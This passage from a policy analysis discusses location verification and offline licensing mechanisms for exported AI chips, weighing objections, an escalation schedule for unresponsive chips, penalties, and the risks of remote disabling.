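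A timed answer reveals a chip's identity and rough location, but it doesn't let anyone read a customer's data or turn the chip off. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could add those powers in a later update, as it already could with the firmware it ships now. Publishing the code and letting outside experts check that the released version matches it would help reassure suspicious buyers, though they would still have to trust whoever holds the signing key.

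Huizenga's text addresses the fear of kill switches with a rule of construction. Under this rule, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area). The rule doesn't forbid Commerce from using its other powers to require either one. A flat ban on remote shutdown would reassure foreign buyers more, but it would also rule out an enforcement tool that some researchers want.

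The main commercial objection is lost sales. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for a defense bill without the chip measures, to avoid harming the American industry. The 1998 defense act is one precedent for this worry. It moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list, so manufacturers needed a license to sell to almost every foreign customer, including allies. American satellite makers then lost market share, and Congress later allowed many satellites off the list. But a location check doesn't stop a lawful sale, so the 1998 act is a closer precedent for a sales ban than for the Chip Security Act.

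The potential loss in China is also limited, because Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, according to Eastland. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Elsewhere, the effect on sales depends on how much the checks inconvenience buyers. A daily automatic check would deter few honest buyers, and the bill asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that carry a mechanism. A buyer in Malaysia, for example, might accept tracking in return for a faster license.

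China's suspicion will be harder to overcome. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on China's opposition to all three bills. Inspections could replace firmware for chips sold legally in China, but Beijing may object to American inspectors too.

| Objection | What better design could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities | Outgoing connections only, very little code, outside review | Some risk of mistakes |
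| Backdoors | No remote commands, published code | Trust in whoever signs the updates |
| Exposure of business data | BIS sees locations only when a check fails | Someone still holds a list of where the chips are |
| Lost sales | Cheap automatic checks, faster licenses for buyers who accept them | Some buyers will refuse any American tracking |
| Chinese suspicion | Inspections instead of firmware | Beijing can reject any American check |

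### When a chip stops answering

A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or smuggled into China. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their mechanisms detect violations but don't enforce the rules on their own, so BIS needs a fixed sequence of responses. The intervals below are examples.

| Time since the last answer | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Retry, and look for an outage that affects the whole site | Whoever runs the check |
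| 14 days | Explain the silence and show evidence, such as a repair record | Owner |
| 21 days | Hold a live walkthrough, or request the chip if it is easy to remove | Auditor or BIS |
| 45 days | Inspect the site and check a random sample of its other chips | Auditor or BIS |
| After the inspection | Correct the registry, or begin enforcement | BIS, with the Justice Department in criminal cases |

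The sequence should move faster when more chips stop responding. If eight chips in one server stop, the cause is probably a fault, and waiting two weeks does little harm. If 500 chips stop on the same night while the rest of the site stays online, an inspector should go within days, because a truck and a cargo flight could get the chips to China before the first letter is due.

BIS should also preserve evidence before it questions the owner. Nvidia can save the attestation history, and the carrier and electricity company can save their records. Otherwise, a dishonest owner would learn from the inquiry what to delete.

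Penalties should depend on what the owner did. An owner who scrapped a chip and forgot to report it might get a warning or a small fine. If an owner has many chips it can't account for, BIS can pause new licenses while it investigates, and it can warn other sellers so they don't fill the owner's next order. BIS could do both long before it has enough evidence to add the owner to the Entity List.

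Refusing an inspection should have consequences too. Under a policy that BIS announced in 2022, if a foreign government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which makes buying US goods harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Four months is too long to wait to inspect a shipment of AI chips, so licenses should require access within days.

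If BIS confirms a violation, it can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. For 500 chips at $30,000 each, that is up to $30 million. Criminal penalties for willful violations include up to 20 years in prison. A shell company with no assets can ignore the fine, and its owner may be beyond the reach of US enforcement. BIS should then trace the sale back to the company that supplied the chips and examine what that company knew.

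### Chips that need a license to run

Even a perfect alarm would not stop a smuggled chip from working at full speed, because its new owner can keep it offline. To address this, the researcher James Petrie proposed offline licensing in 2024, under which a chip would work only with an up-to-date license from a regulator.

The license would be a small signed file that allows one named chip a certain amount of use. The chip would check the signature, count down the allowance, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. The owner would then request another file. Petrie calls the licensing "offline" because the file can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

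His design would use a firmware update, but the chip must already have three security features:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed. Otherwise the owner could install a version that never asks for a license.
- **Rollback protection.** The chip refuses older signed versions. Otherwise the owner could go back to the one from before the requirement.
- **Secure permanent memory.** The chip remembers how much allowance is left when the power is off. Otherwise the owner could reset the count or use the same license twice.

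Petrie thought chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year, and that public documents suggested the H100 had all three. He acknowledged that someone with physical access and the right equipment could still defeat the system, though doing so on thousands of chips would be difficult. Owners of chips already deployed could also decline the update, so the method suits new exports best.

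Ansari describes a similar scheme from the research organization RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Ten thousand smuggled H100s would then do the work of about 100. The basic idea has a commercial precedent in Intel's processors, some of which have features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari still rates remote disabling as requiring R&D, and as politically speculative because many governments would not accept another country being able to shut down their computers.

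A sturdier version would build the lock into the chip's circuitry. Ansari summarizes a later design by Petrie with thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But adding them would require a new chip design, and the new chips would take years to spread through the market.

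Offline licensing goes beyond verification because it lets a regulator stop a chip from working as well as find out where it is, so errors do much more harm. If a location check wrongly flags 5,000 chips, their owners have to answer questions, whereas honest customers would lose their computing power if BIS wrongly withheld licenses from the same chips. A long outage at the licensing office could affect every chip due for renewal. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips indefinitely.

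The license period involves a similar trade-off. With a 90-day license, a chip stolen on day 10 works normally for another 80 days. A seven-day license would cut that to less than a week, but data centers would have to renew thousands of licenses every week and would have little time to fix a failed renewal.

Offline licensing would also make China's accusation about kill switches true. BIS should therefore keep offline licensing separate from the location checks planned for 2027 and give it its own legal authority, security tests and right of appeal. If one firmware update combined the two, buyers who might accept a location check would have a good reason to refuse both.
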